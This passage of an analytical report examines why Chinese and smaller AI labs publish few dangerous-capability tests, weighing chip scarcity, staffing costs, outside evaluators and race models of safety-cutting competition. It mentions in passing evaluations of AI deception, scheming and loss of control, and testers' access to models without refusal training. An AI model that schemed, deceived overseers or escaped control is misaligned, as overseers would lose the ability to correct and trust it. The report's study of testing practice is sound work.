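None of these published runs tested dangerous capabilities, and a serious attempt to break into a computer network would probably take longer. The figures also omit some costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of testing security agents, excludes infrastructure, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing results. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggested that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year. The illustrative $1 million for one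 model fits that estimate.

A $1 million round of tests would equal about 0.5% of what Z.ai spent on research computing in a year, 0.7% of what MiniMax spent and 0.02% of what OpenAI spent. Denain and Wu estimate that only 12.3% of Z.ai's spending, or about $27 million, went on the final training runs that produce released models, so the tests would cost nearly 4% as much as a year's final runs. The other 88% went on experiments, synthetic data and other work that did not directly produce a released model, and a lab that wanted to run the tests could take chips from that work.

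### What raises the bill

Costs rise quickly with the length of the task. At each step an agent usually rereads the record of everything it has done so far. If every step adds *k* tokens to that record, the total it reads over *n* steps is:

*k* × *n* × (*n* + 1) / 2

An agent rereads its earlier tokens at each step, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the reading. If it adds 1,000 tokens per step, it reads about five million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200. Labs can reduce the computation, but not eliminate it, by storing and reusing part of the earlier work. As models become able to work for longer, tests have to get longer too.

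How a lab sets up the agent matters about as much. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a $22,000 series of tests in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the agent's configuration. A lab trying to find the most a model can do may have to try many set-ups, including expensive ones, so the illustrative twenty-fold allowance is not excessive. Some benchmarks save money by cutting runs short. *Beyond Success Rate*, for example, stopped any run that exceeded its budget and counted it as a failure. This is sensible for comparing products, but a lab cannot do the same in a safety test because it could make a dangerous model look harmless.

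Labs also have to repeat tests, because later training can add abilities that an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) lacked. Testing four checkpoints takes four times as much compute as testing one. An open-weight developer that wants to test its model without safeguards also needs compute to retrain a copy.

If each attempt used 20 million tokens and the lab tested four checkpoints, the illustrative bill would rise from $1 million to $16 million. That is 7% of Z.ai's annual spending on research computing and 60% of what it spent on final training runs, but only about 0.3% of OpenAI's spending on research computing. Scarcity could therefore explain why a Chinese start-up does not test every release exhaustively. It is a much weaker explanation for running no dangerous-capability tests at all, since 5,000 short runs might cost $10,000 to $20,000.

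### Does testing need the scarcest chips?

Chinese labs have the most trouble getting the chips that are best for training. But most testing is inference, which means running a finished model, and older or weaker chips can often do it. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, for example, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic more slowly. ChinaTalk nevertheless considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving a model to users because of its large memory bandwidth. Counting chips in H100-equivalents therefore understates how much testing Chinese labs could do.

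ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion from the workloads Chinese companies run. It suggests that China may have ample computing power for inference but too few of the best chips to train new models quickly. The evidence is weak because the analysis assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, and it calls that assumption one of the most contested in the calculation. A start-up also can't use spare chips in a provincial data centre without a contract.

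Moonshot's experience is evidence against the idea that inference compute is plentiful. The company ran out of capacity to serve customers, and its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs a lot of memory just to run. Huawei's large systems may not help much. Labs running long agent tests need cheaper tokens, and Graylin thinks these systems are a viable way to speed up training but much less effective at reducing the cost of each token.

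Chinese labs could also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk doubted that they could use them for large-scale training because of delays in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that distance should not be much of a barrier and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were probably a bigger one. Graylin's contacts say frontier training already happens offshore, which supports the reader's point about distance. A set of invented hacking tasks contains no user data, so neither objection would stop a lab from testing overseas.

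### Does scarcity fit the differences between labs?

A shortage of chips should not stop a lab from writing a safety framework, yet none of the three Chinese companies graded in the AI Safety Index has published one. A framework can be useful even if the lab lacks the chips to test against its thresholds, because it can commit the lab to a few tests that need little compute, or to delaying a release when it can't run the tests.

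Chip scarcity also does not explain well which benchmarks labs run. Chinese developers regularly publish long tables of scores for coding, mathematics and office work. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that Moonshot reported especially strong results for K3 on web searches and business workflows. Testing whether a model can exploit a security flaw uses the same machines as testing whether it can repair one, and Z.ai, for example, had the capacity to run CyberGym on GLM-5. A chip shortage might reduce the total number of tests, but it does not by itself give labs a reason to choose the flattering ones. The better explanation is that labs run benchmarks of ability because good scores help sell the model.

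Alibaba has far more computing power than DeepSeek, yet neither reported any dangerous-capability tests for the model the index graded. This is some evidence that scarcity doesn't explain the gap, though it is unclear how much of Alibaba's capacity its Qwen model team can use. Much of that capacity serves paying customers, just as a large part of Google's computing power is unavailable to Google DeepMind.

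The comparison among American companies is clearer. xAI had about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, and received a D- for risk assessment. Epoch AI reports that xAI's parent company, SpaceX, now rents spare capacity to Anthropic and Google. Meta had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic but reported less testing. Mistral, which can buy American chips, reported none, although it may lack the money for them.

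These cases show that having plenty of chips does not make a lab test thoroughly. Scarcity could still matter, because a lab may need both the chips and the will to test. A lab that has few chips but tests anyway would be better evidence of whether scarcity prevents testing. Z.ai comes closest, with its cyber tests and delayed release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It had little computing power by American standards. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Z.ai had raised new capital by August 2026, so its chips may have been less scarce than before, but the shortage had not ended when it changed its approach.

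RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls limit the whole Chinese AI industry more than any single project. Chinese companies can put enough chips into one important training run even though they lack the capacity to deploy AI on the American scale. The article is about training, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to testing, which needs far fewer chips. A lab that can gather the chips to train a frontier model can usually find the chips to test it, if its managers think the tests are important enough.

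### Launch weeks and engineers

The best reply is that annual averages hide a shortage in the weeks before launch. A lab can't test the final version of a model until training ends, and by then everyone wants to launch. The lab may lack a large block of chips for those few weeks, along with engineers who know how to use them.

A rough calculation shows how much the timing matters. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100-equivalent processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the 500 billion tokens in the illustrative programme, including its twenty-fold allowance, would take 625,000 chip-hours. Z.ai's research budget would have rented about 12,300 chips all year at $2 an hour, a price within the range Denain and Wu use.

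| Time allowed for tests | Chips needed | Share of the 12,300 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 71 | 0.6% |
| Two weeks | 1,860 | 15% |
| Three days | 8,680 | 70% |

The tests would take most of the company's research chips if they were all run in the three days before a launch, but would barely be noticeable if spread over a year. A lab can avoid the worst of this by testing earlier checkpoints and repeating only the most important tests on the final model, but not if it sets its launch date only a week in advance.

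Moonshot's shortage supports this reply less than it first appears to. The surge of customers came after K3 went on sale, so it could not have interfered with tests before the launch. It could have crowded out tests in the following days, which mattered because Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. Releasing the weights may ease the shortage. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that it lets a company draw on computing capacity that others have built, since they can host the model themselves. But that capacity becomes available only once the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

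A shortage of computing capacity at launch can explain a delay of weeks or months in publishing safety results much better than it can explain why results never appear, since labs should be able to run the missing tests once demand settles. Some results do come out late, but SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for the great majority of the models it counted, many of which were released long enough ago for the launch rush to be over.

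The shortage of engineers lasts longer. The people who can get the most out of a model in a test are often the same people who can make it run on Huawei chips, and any lab that uses both Nvidia and Chinese hardware has to keep adapting its models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo expects Z.ai to rent Huawei capacity and prepare selected models for both kinds of chip. Export controls could plausibly reduce elicitation by drawing engineers away from it, even at a lab that has enough chips for the tests. No one has published how many engineers Chinese labs have moved from testing to adapting models, or whether the labs had assigned any to dangerous-capability tests in the first place.

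More chips would not necessarily lead to more testing. In July Moonshot was turning customers away and would probably have used any extra machines to serve them, because the incentives that lead labs to put testing aside in a shortage also affect how they use new capacity. Extra chips might lead to more testing if Washington attached conditions to them. Several of Graylin's contacts volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation. He favours a set of tests that both countries recognise and a conditional trial in which Washington removes a few companies from its lists. Making the trial depend on those tests would show whether labs that blame the chip shortage are willing to test when it eases.

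## Firm size: staff, fixed costs and bought-in testing

Staff probably cost more than chips in a testing programme, and a lab has to hire many of its testing staff before it can run any tests. A biologist has to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Security engineers have to build isolated computer networks that the model can attack without harming anyone. Someone also needs the authority to stop a release. These costs are largely fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small lab's budget.

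Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest workable team has two biosecurity specialists, three people who can break into networks, four engineers to build and run the tests, and a manager who can delay a launch. Those ten people would be 5% of the staff at a 200-person lab but 0.2% at a company with 5,000 employees. A small lab could hire some of the specialists for a few weeks at a time, but it would still need to build a complete test network.

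A lab can reuse its test networks and questions until its models solve nearly all of them, so testing costs less per model when a lab releases models frequently, as Chinese labs do.

### What a $25 million programme would mean for a small lab

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, based his $25 million estimate on the budgets of two non-profit evaluators, which he put at $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He rounded up the total because companies pay higher salaries. He expected the next generation of training runs to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the programme would add 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion run. For a small lab with an assumed total budget of $500 million, it would take 5%.

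The table shows the same calculation for the research computing budgets that Denain and Wu found, and adds a smaller programme the size of METR.

| Budget | $5 million programme | $25 million programme |
|---|---|---|
| Next-generation training run, $25 billion | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's research computing in 2024, $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Small lab's total budget, $500 million (assumed) | 1% | 5% |
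| Z.ai's research computing in the year to mid-2025, $216 million | 2.3% | 12% |
| MiniMax's research computing in the year to September 2025, $141 million | 3.5% | 18% |

The percentages for the three named companies are somewhat too high because their budgets in the table leave out salaries. Even so, the larger programme would have been a serious expense for Z.ai or MiniMax in 2025, while the smaller one looks affordable.

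One lab might need more or less than $25 million. Apollo tests models for several developers, so a single lab should not need to match its whole budget. But outside evaluators get some of what they need from the labs. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it gives them free credits for running its models.

The main objection to Alexander's estimate is that it omits delay and complexity, which is why people at AI labs suggested a figure ten times higher. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* compares safety staff to Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees (2.5%) but, the post argues, slows the business by far more than that.

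This is a good reason to think that testing costs more than $25 million, but it does little to show that firm size explains the gap in publishing. Ten times the estimate would be $250 million, more than Z.ai's entire research computing budget, but most of the extra cost comes from delay and coordination, which tend to cost smaller companies less. A small lab has fewer teams to coordinate, and a two-week delay costs it about 4% of a year's sales, the same share as at a large lab. The exception is a start-up running out of cash, which might not survive a late launch.

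### How much money and how many people the labs have

Some of the Chinese start-ups have become much richer since 2025. According to a news summary by ETO, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led a funding round of 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion). Large institutional investors, including the Chinese government, provided 30 billion yuan of this. Alexander's $25 million would be less than half a percent of the total. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its valuation depends partly on expected state support. Such a company is under less pressure than most to save money on testing.

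Z.ai's plan to commit about $1.5 billion to interpretability also strongly suggests that it could have afforded a $25 million testing programme in 2026. Size is a more plausible explanation in Moonshot's case, because a full programme could have cost up to a quarter of its annual recurring revenue, which had only just passed $100 million after it released K2.5.

Staff numbers are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies and asked each for the approximate size of its safety teams. Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, saying its Safety Center had "10+" technical staff. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, including dangerous-capability evaluations and efforts to stop models scheming. Anthropic named separate groups for alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards. Both companies probably have far more safety staff than Z.ai.

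Ten people could run a useful set of dangerous-capability evaluations, but Z.ai's team has other work. The company described the team's job as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that detect harmful content, and listed no longer-term safety research. Anthropic used eleven biology and chemistry experts for one part of its tests of Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai would need a larger team or different priorities to do the same, and it has the money to hire.

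### Large companies that report little testing

In December 2025 Alibaba's parent group was worth almost 70 times as much as Z.ai, but Alibaba and Z.ai both received an F for risk assessment, and neither reported a test in any of the five areas. Size by itself therefore doesn't determine how much testing a company reports. SemiAnalysis's review covered Tencent and ByteDance, which the index does not, and found no full set of published dangerous-capability tests for a frontier text model from either.

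ChinaTalk reports that Baidu and ByteDance, both large companies, sell safety testing to others, often as an extension of their existing cybersecurity products. Much of this market consists of helping customers pass the content-security assessment. But a company with a cybersecurity business already employs people who could test whether its own model can break into a network.

Larger American companies don't consistently get better grades either. Google is much larger than Anthropic but got the same grade for risk assessment, and Meta did worse than Anthropic despite having far more money. xAI did worse still, even with SpaceX's backing, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Mistral fits the size explanation better, since it is small and reported no tests.

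Despite these comparisons, a lab might still need to reach a certain size before it can test thoroughly, even if many labs above that size choose not to. All five companies that reported tests in four or more areas are American and have much larger resources than Mistral or the Chinese start-ups. A lab that took on these commitments while it was still small would be evidence against such a size threshold.

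### Anthropic in 2023

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when it was far smaller than it is today. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that such frameworks commit a developer to testing its models and to protecting the weights of the more dangerous ones from theft. Anthropic accepted these obligations without knowing how much they would cost as its models improved.

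Anthropic's founders seem to have mattered more than its size. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it has several safety teams because of its mission and its origin as a safety research lab. It could probably also recruit specialists who wanted to work on safety and might have turned down a lab that treated testing as a formality.

Anthropic's example may not fully apply to a small lab today. Models in 2023 could do less, so they took less work to test, and a new lab in 2026 would have to build harder tasks from the start. But this is a reason for a small lab to publish only a modest framework and run only a few tests, not to skip both.

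Z.ai's decision to withhold one of its safety plans is harder still to explain by its size, because a company of any size can publish a document it has already written. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published that July, the company, then called Zhipu, said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe and controllable, but preferred not to publish it because its models had not reached that level.

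Size may better explain which tests a small lab runs. Z.ai's published tests of GLM-5.3 cover cyber risk, where a free public benchmark exists and the lab's own programmers can interpret the results. Biological tests are harder for a software company, because few of its staff will know whether a laboratory protocol would work. A small lab is therefore likely to start with cyber tests and add biological ones later, if at all. But cyber scores also help sell a coding model, so Z.ai may also have had a commercial reason to choose cyber tests.

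Even in biology, a small lab can do something at little fixed cost by using existing question sets, as xAI largely did.

### Company size and the model team

A large company can have a small safety team, or a large one with no say over releases. ByteDance can afford a large team, and in August 2026 Chinese media reported that it had set up a department for AI data and safety. According to TechNode, the department ranks alongside Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Because it has equal rank and is not part of Seed, the department might be able to challenge Seed over a launch.

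The department's reported work is nearly all about data, however. The department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. It finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards and checks quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. None of the reported tasks is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Removing instructions for making weapons from the training data can make a model safer, but someone still has to test whether the finished model can work them out.

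There is no public sign that the department can stop a release. Its predecessor supported Seed and the company's apps, and a support team doesn't usually overrule the people it serves. The department's rank could become useful if ByteDance later adds evaluators to it.

Even American labs with thousands of employees may lack an internal body that can stop a release on its own. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement.

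In a testing programme, the decision to delay a model may be easier for a small lab. Liang kept full voting control of DeepSeek in its funding round, so he could presumably delay a model himself without creating a committee, though the risk is that nobody could make him do so.

New Chinese rules may also reduce the cost of setting up a review body. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that ten government institutions issued final measures on AI ethics reviews in April 2026. Companies must set up committees to review projects before they go ahead, but can pay outside service centres to do the reviews. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. A small lab can therefore share the cost of reviewers with a centre's other customers, although approving a project at the start is very different from testing the resulting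 model.

### Buying tests from outside

Even the richest labs pay outsiders or ask them for help with testing. The table shows what the five companies that answered the 2026 survey said about testing before release. Evaluators find a model without refusal training especially useful because it attempts dangerous tasks that the public version would refuse.

| Developer | Outside testers it named | Deepest access it reported giving |
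|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US and UK government institutes, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Model without refusal training or filters |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with filters switched off |
| Meta | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Model without refusal training or filters |
| Anthropic | UK government institute | Not stated |
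| Z.ai | None | Not applicable |

Apollo tested models for three of these companies, and Irregular and SecureBio for two each. An evaluator can build a test once and use it for several clients, so small labs could avoid most of the fixed cost by hiring one. If ten labs equally funded an organisation with Apollo's estimated $15 million budget, each would pay $1.5 million a year, which is 0.7% of what Z.ai spent on research computing and 1.1% of what MiniMax spent.

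These evaluators have limited capacity. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because the two organisations were already working on a longer assessment. If METR lacks capacity for some of OpenAI's work, it is unlikely to have much time for a start-up in Beijing. Chinese labs might also hesitate to give an American organisation an unreleased model.

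ChinaTalk notes that philanthropists pay for much of the deeper safety work in the West, so it doesn't have to make a profit. Chinese evaluators mostly lack this funding. They have to sell their services, and most customers need approval from the regulator. An earlier version of the Chinese requirements, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, let companies do the safety assessment themselves or have someone else do it. RealAI and a NetEase subsidiary both sell such services, and CSET's translation of the final standard lists them among the organisations that drafted it, so they know what the regulator wants.

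RealAI may be able to do more than that. ChinaTalk reports that it offers adversarial testing and monitoring after release, publishes serious safety research, and works on scenarios in which people lose control of AI. A competitor, BotSmart, advertises tests of "ideological alignment". The Chinese developer SenseTime has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI, but RealAI would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has, so it is unclear whether any lab pays for its more advanced services.

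ChinaTalk also writes that Zhipu has publicly said it uses NetEase for dangerous-capability assessments before release. If so, small size hasn't prevented at least one Chinese lab from buying this kind of test. In that statement, Zhipu didn't say which capabilities NetEase tested or what it found, and the company has given different answers elsewhere.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said in answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) in July that it intended to share its model with independent organisations, but it would not name them. By November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had reported that the company had worked with CAICT, a state research institute, on "general safety issues". In 2026, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

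These answers could be consistent if Z.ai stopped using outside testers when it moved to a newer model. Or Z.ai may have read the question narrowly. The institute asked about organisations with no financial ties to the company, which might exclude a paid supplier such as NetEase. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind listed testers they pay, so Z.ai would have been applying a stricter standard than they did.

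xAI changed in the opposite direction. It reported no outside testing in July 2025, but by November it said that unnamed evaluators had tested Grok 4 before its release, with one having access for more than five weeks. A change that quick has more to do with a company's decisions than with its size.

### Whether Chinese evaluators see models before release

Z.ai's answer from November 2025 is the clearest sign that Chinese evaluators sometimes get early access. The company said it had given outside evaluators a version of GLM-4.6 without refusal training, set no limit on queries, and let them publish without its approval once the model was released. As described, those terms were more generous than OpenAI's, which capped queries and required approval to publish pre-release results. But the institute's only source was Z.ai, and the broad phrase "general safety issues" could refer mostly to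 content issues.

CAICT can test more than content. ChinAI reports that in July 2025 it published risk ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating nine medium risk and two high risk. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also tested DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning. They called this a new type of content security risk, so this test was still partly about content. In February 2026, according to AI Safety in China, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. A small lab that registers for CAICT's evaluations may now be able to get some of these tests without building them itself.

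The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical team. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and proprietary models, according to Triolo in Graylin and colleagues. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. Those companies may also be reluctant to volunteer their models because the laboratory develops its own.

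The laboratory has at least shown that a Chinese developer can publish this kind of work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in 2025 the laboratory published a strategy for reducing risks and the results of its own frontier risk evaluations. The work was easier to pay for because the laboratory has state support and doesn't depend on model sales as a start-up does, but Alibaba and Tencent could also pay for it.

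Other groups can test Chinese models without an invitation from the developers. Concordia AI runs a platform that independently monitors risks from frontier models. It reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was not. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the abilities and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, using both its own tests and Z.ai's reported results.

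Western evaluators also mostly depend on a lab's invitation to test a model before release. METR and Apollo can't require OpenAI or Google DeepMind to give them access. A Chinese start-up could similarly invite RealAI or CAICT to test its models without hiring a large staff.

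## Why a lab that is behind might cut testing: the race models

A lab with enough chips, staff and outside help to test a model may still skip the tests because a rival is about to release first. Researchers have studied this pressure with race models, simplified mathematical descriptions of competitors who can move faster by taking less care. Most of these models describe teams or countries racing for one decisive technology, and none deals with safety testing at particular companies. But they show when a competitor would rather cut safety than lose.

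### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

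A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI first, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose *s* = 1, because it would have no reason to hurry.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *D*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. To overtake the leader, it has to set its own safety more than *D* below the leader's, which gives it an expected value just under *s* − *D*. Undercutting therefore pays when:

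*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, or more simply, *e* × *s* > *D*

The highest safety level the leader can afford without tempting the follower is *D* / *e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than *e*. The follower's threat is to drop to a level *D* below that:

*D* / *e* − *D* = (1 − *e*) × *D* / *e*

The leader's safety level matches the formula that Armstrong and his co-authors give for this case. They don't write out the follower's formula, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives both as a special case of a broader model.

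With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the follower chooses 0.2. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it waits or undercuts. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the follower would expect 0.25 from waiting but nearly 0.3 from undercutting, so it would undercut. The table shows what happens at other gaps with the same enmity.

| Gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance that the leader causes a disaster |
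|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |

In this model, halving the gap between the leader and the follower halves the safety of both teams. The follower never builds anything, but the leader takes less care because the follower might overtake it. If Chinese labs are catching up, the model therefore predicts less caution at the American labs too.

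The follower's safety is also a fixed share of the leader's, 1 − *e*, as long as the gap is smaller than *e*. Competition can therefore explain why a lab that is behind takes less care than the leader. It can explain why that lab takes no precautions at all only if the lab considers losing the race as bad as a disaster, or if the gap has closed completely, in which case the leader takes none either.

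### Hidden capabilities and more teams

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
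| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Each then has the same chance of winning, and cutting safety could spoil a win it would have had anyway. When a team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety the most. In a two-team race, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6. The stronger team can be more careful because it is probably ahead.

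More teams make the race more dangerous in every row of the table, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than haste. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 5, for example, going from two teams to five would lower the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

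In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a disaster more likely. They also find that in a large enough market, firms race for artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

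### Whether laggards take more risk

In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the weaker side some chance of winning and vary how much a small lead matters, which they call decisiveness. Both sides cut safety more when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. They stay careful when luck matters a lot, because cutting safety then barely improves their chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be higher when a new technology builds on an existing one. That may describe commercial AI, where labs mostly improve on methods they already use.

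What competitors know about each other can raise or lower the risk. A country may give up racing if it can see that it is far behind, but it will cut safety if it can see that it is close. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that open information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. One of their historical examples is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States believed the Soviet Union was well ahead and rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A mistaken belief about being behind can thus speed up a race, but the missile counts are little evidence of how carefully either side built its missiles.

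Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper marked as a preliminary draft, ask more directly when the side that is behind gambles. In their model, two countries gain knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period, they can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that they can build, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. The first to deploy successfully wins, but any deployment can cause a disaster that harms both.

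In this model, a laggard takes reckless risks only if losing would be very bad for it and its inferior technology has a decent chance of winning. If it is too far behind, it waits. If it catches up, it can deploy something just as powerful with less danger. In one of the paper's examples, a laggard that deploys its best technology runs an 11% risk of disaster, but after moving up one level of knowledge, it could deploy equally capable technology with a 1% risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a desperate laggard, whereas in Armstrong's model a closer race is always more dangerous.

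The two models differ because Stafford and his co-authors assume that a country learns to use a given technology more safely as its knowledge grows. This may not hold for an AI lab that catches up by copying a rival's methods. Such a lab could match the leader's benchmark scores without learning how to test for misuse.

In the same model, making a technology slightly safer can also increase the overall danger. With fairly low enmity, neither country deploys its most powerful version if the risk of disaster is above about 20% per attempt, but both do if it is below about 17%. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both countries would then deploy. Likewise, adding a modest safeguard might lead a lab to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

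Helping the weaker side can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that buy computing power and divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a competitor that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals often reduces the danger, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more concerned can increase it. This weakens the argument that Washington should let Chinese labs have more chips for the sake of safety, because those labs don't appear to be more careful than the leading American ones.

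*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a different kind of help, in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for winning are high, whether this deal can prevent a race depends on how far behind the laggard is.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race game in pairs, as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also increased the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

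The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% made unsafe choices about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices.

The clearest of the other patterns was that players copied each other. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing unsafely next by roughly 80% to 90%.

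The finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant without players' first choices. But for a player who had just chosen unsafely against a safe opponent, the published estimates suggest that a larger lead went with slightly more unsafe choices.

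The experiment therefore supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals more than the idea that players who are behind are especially careless. The game was also short, and each risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm many other people.

### When buyers, courts and regulators reward safety

Drug companies also race to sell new products, but they generally test them thoroughly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says the most plausible reason is that markets, liability law and regulation make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. These pressures set a minimum level of safety that competition cannot easily push them below. The paper, written while all three worked at OpenAI, argues that AI companies face weaker versions of the same pressures.

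Markets reward safety if buyers can tell how safe a product is and will pay more for a safer one. The company also has to know this about its own product. With AI, both the buyer and the developer may know too little. A business choosing a coding model can compare prices and benchmark scores, but it can't easily find out whether the model would help someone attack a power grid.

Markets work even less well when the victims aren't the customers. Askell and her co-authors compare this to a faulty car brake, which can injure pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. Business customers have a good reason to avoid a model that leaks their data, but much less reason to pay for biological weapons tests that mainly protect strangers. Market pressure should therefore produce more testing of a model's reliability and privacy than of its dangerous capabilities.

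Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only if someone can trace the harm to that company and it has enough money to pay. Regulators can require tests before anyone gets hurt, but they need to understand the technology, and companies may move to a country with looser rules.

Even if these pressures work well, competition can lead each company to invest less in safety than it would without rivals. All the companies might prefer that everyone take more care, but each fears falling behind if it acts alone. Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, share the gains from cooperating and the losses from racing, and have little to lose if a rival cheats and little to gain by cheating themselves. Trust may be particularly hard to establish between American and Chinese labs, which can't easily check each other's unpublished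 work.

The paper mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit. It describes this as a pessimistic simplification and warns that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The least realistic assumption in Armstrong's model is that one winner takes everything. AI companies sell similar models and release new ones every few months, so a lab that loses one launch can try again. Askell and her co-authors call this a perpetual race and point out that it can still reward speed, especially when competitors are close. But a lab that releases late can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for clearer regulation.

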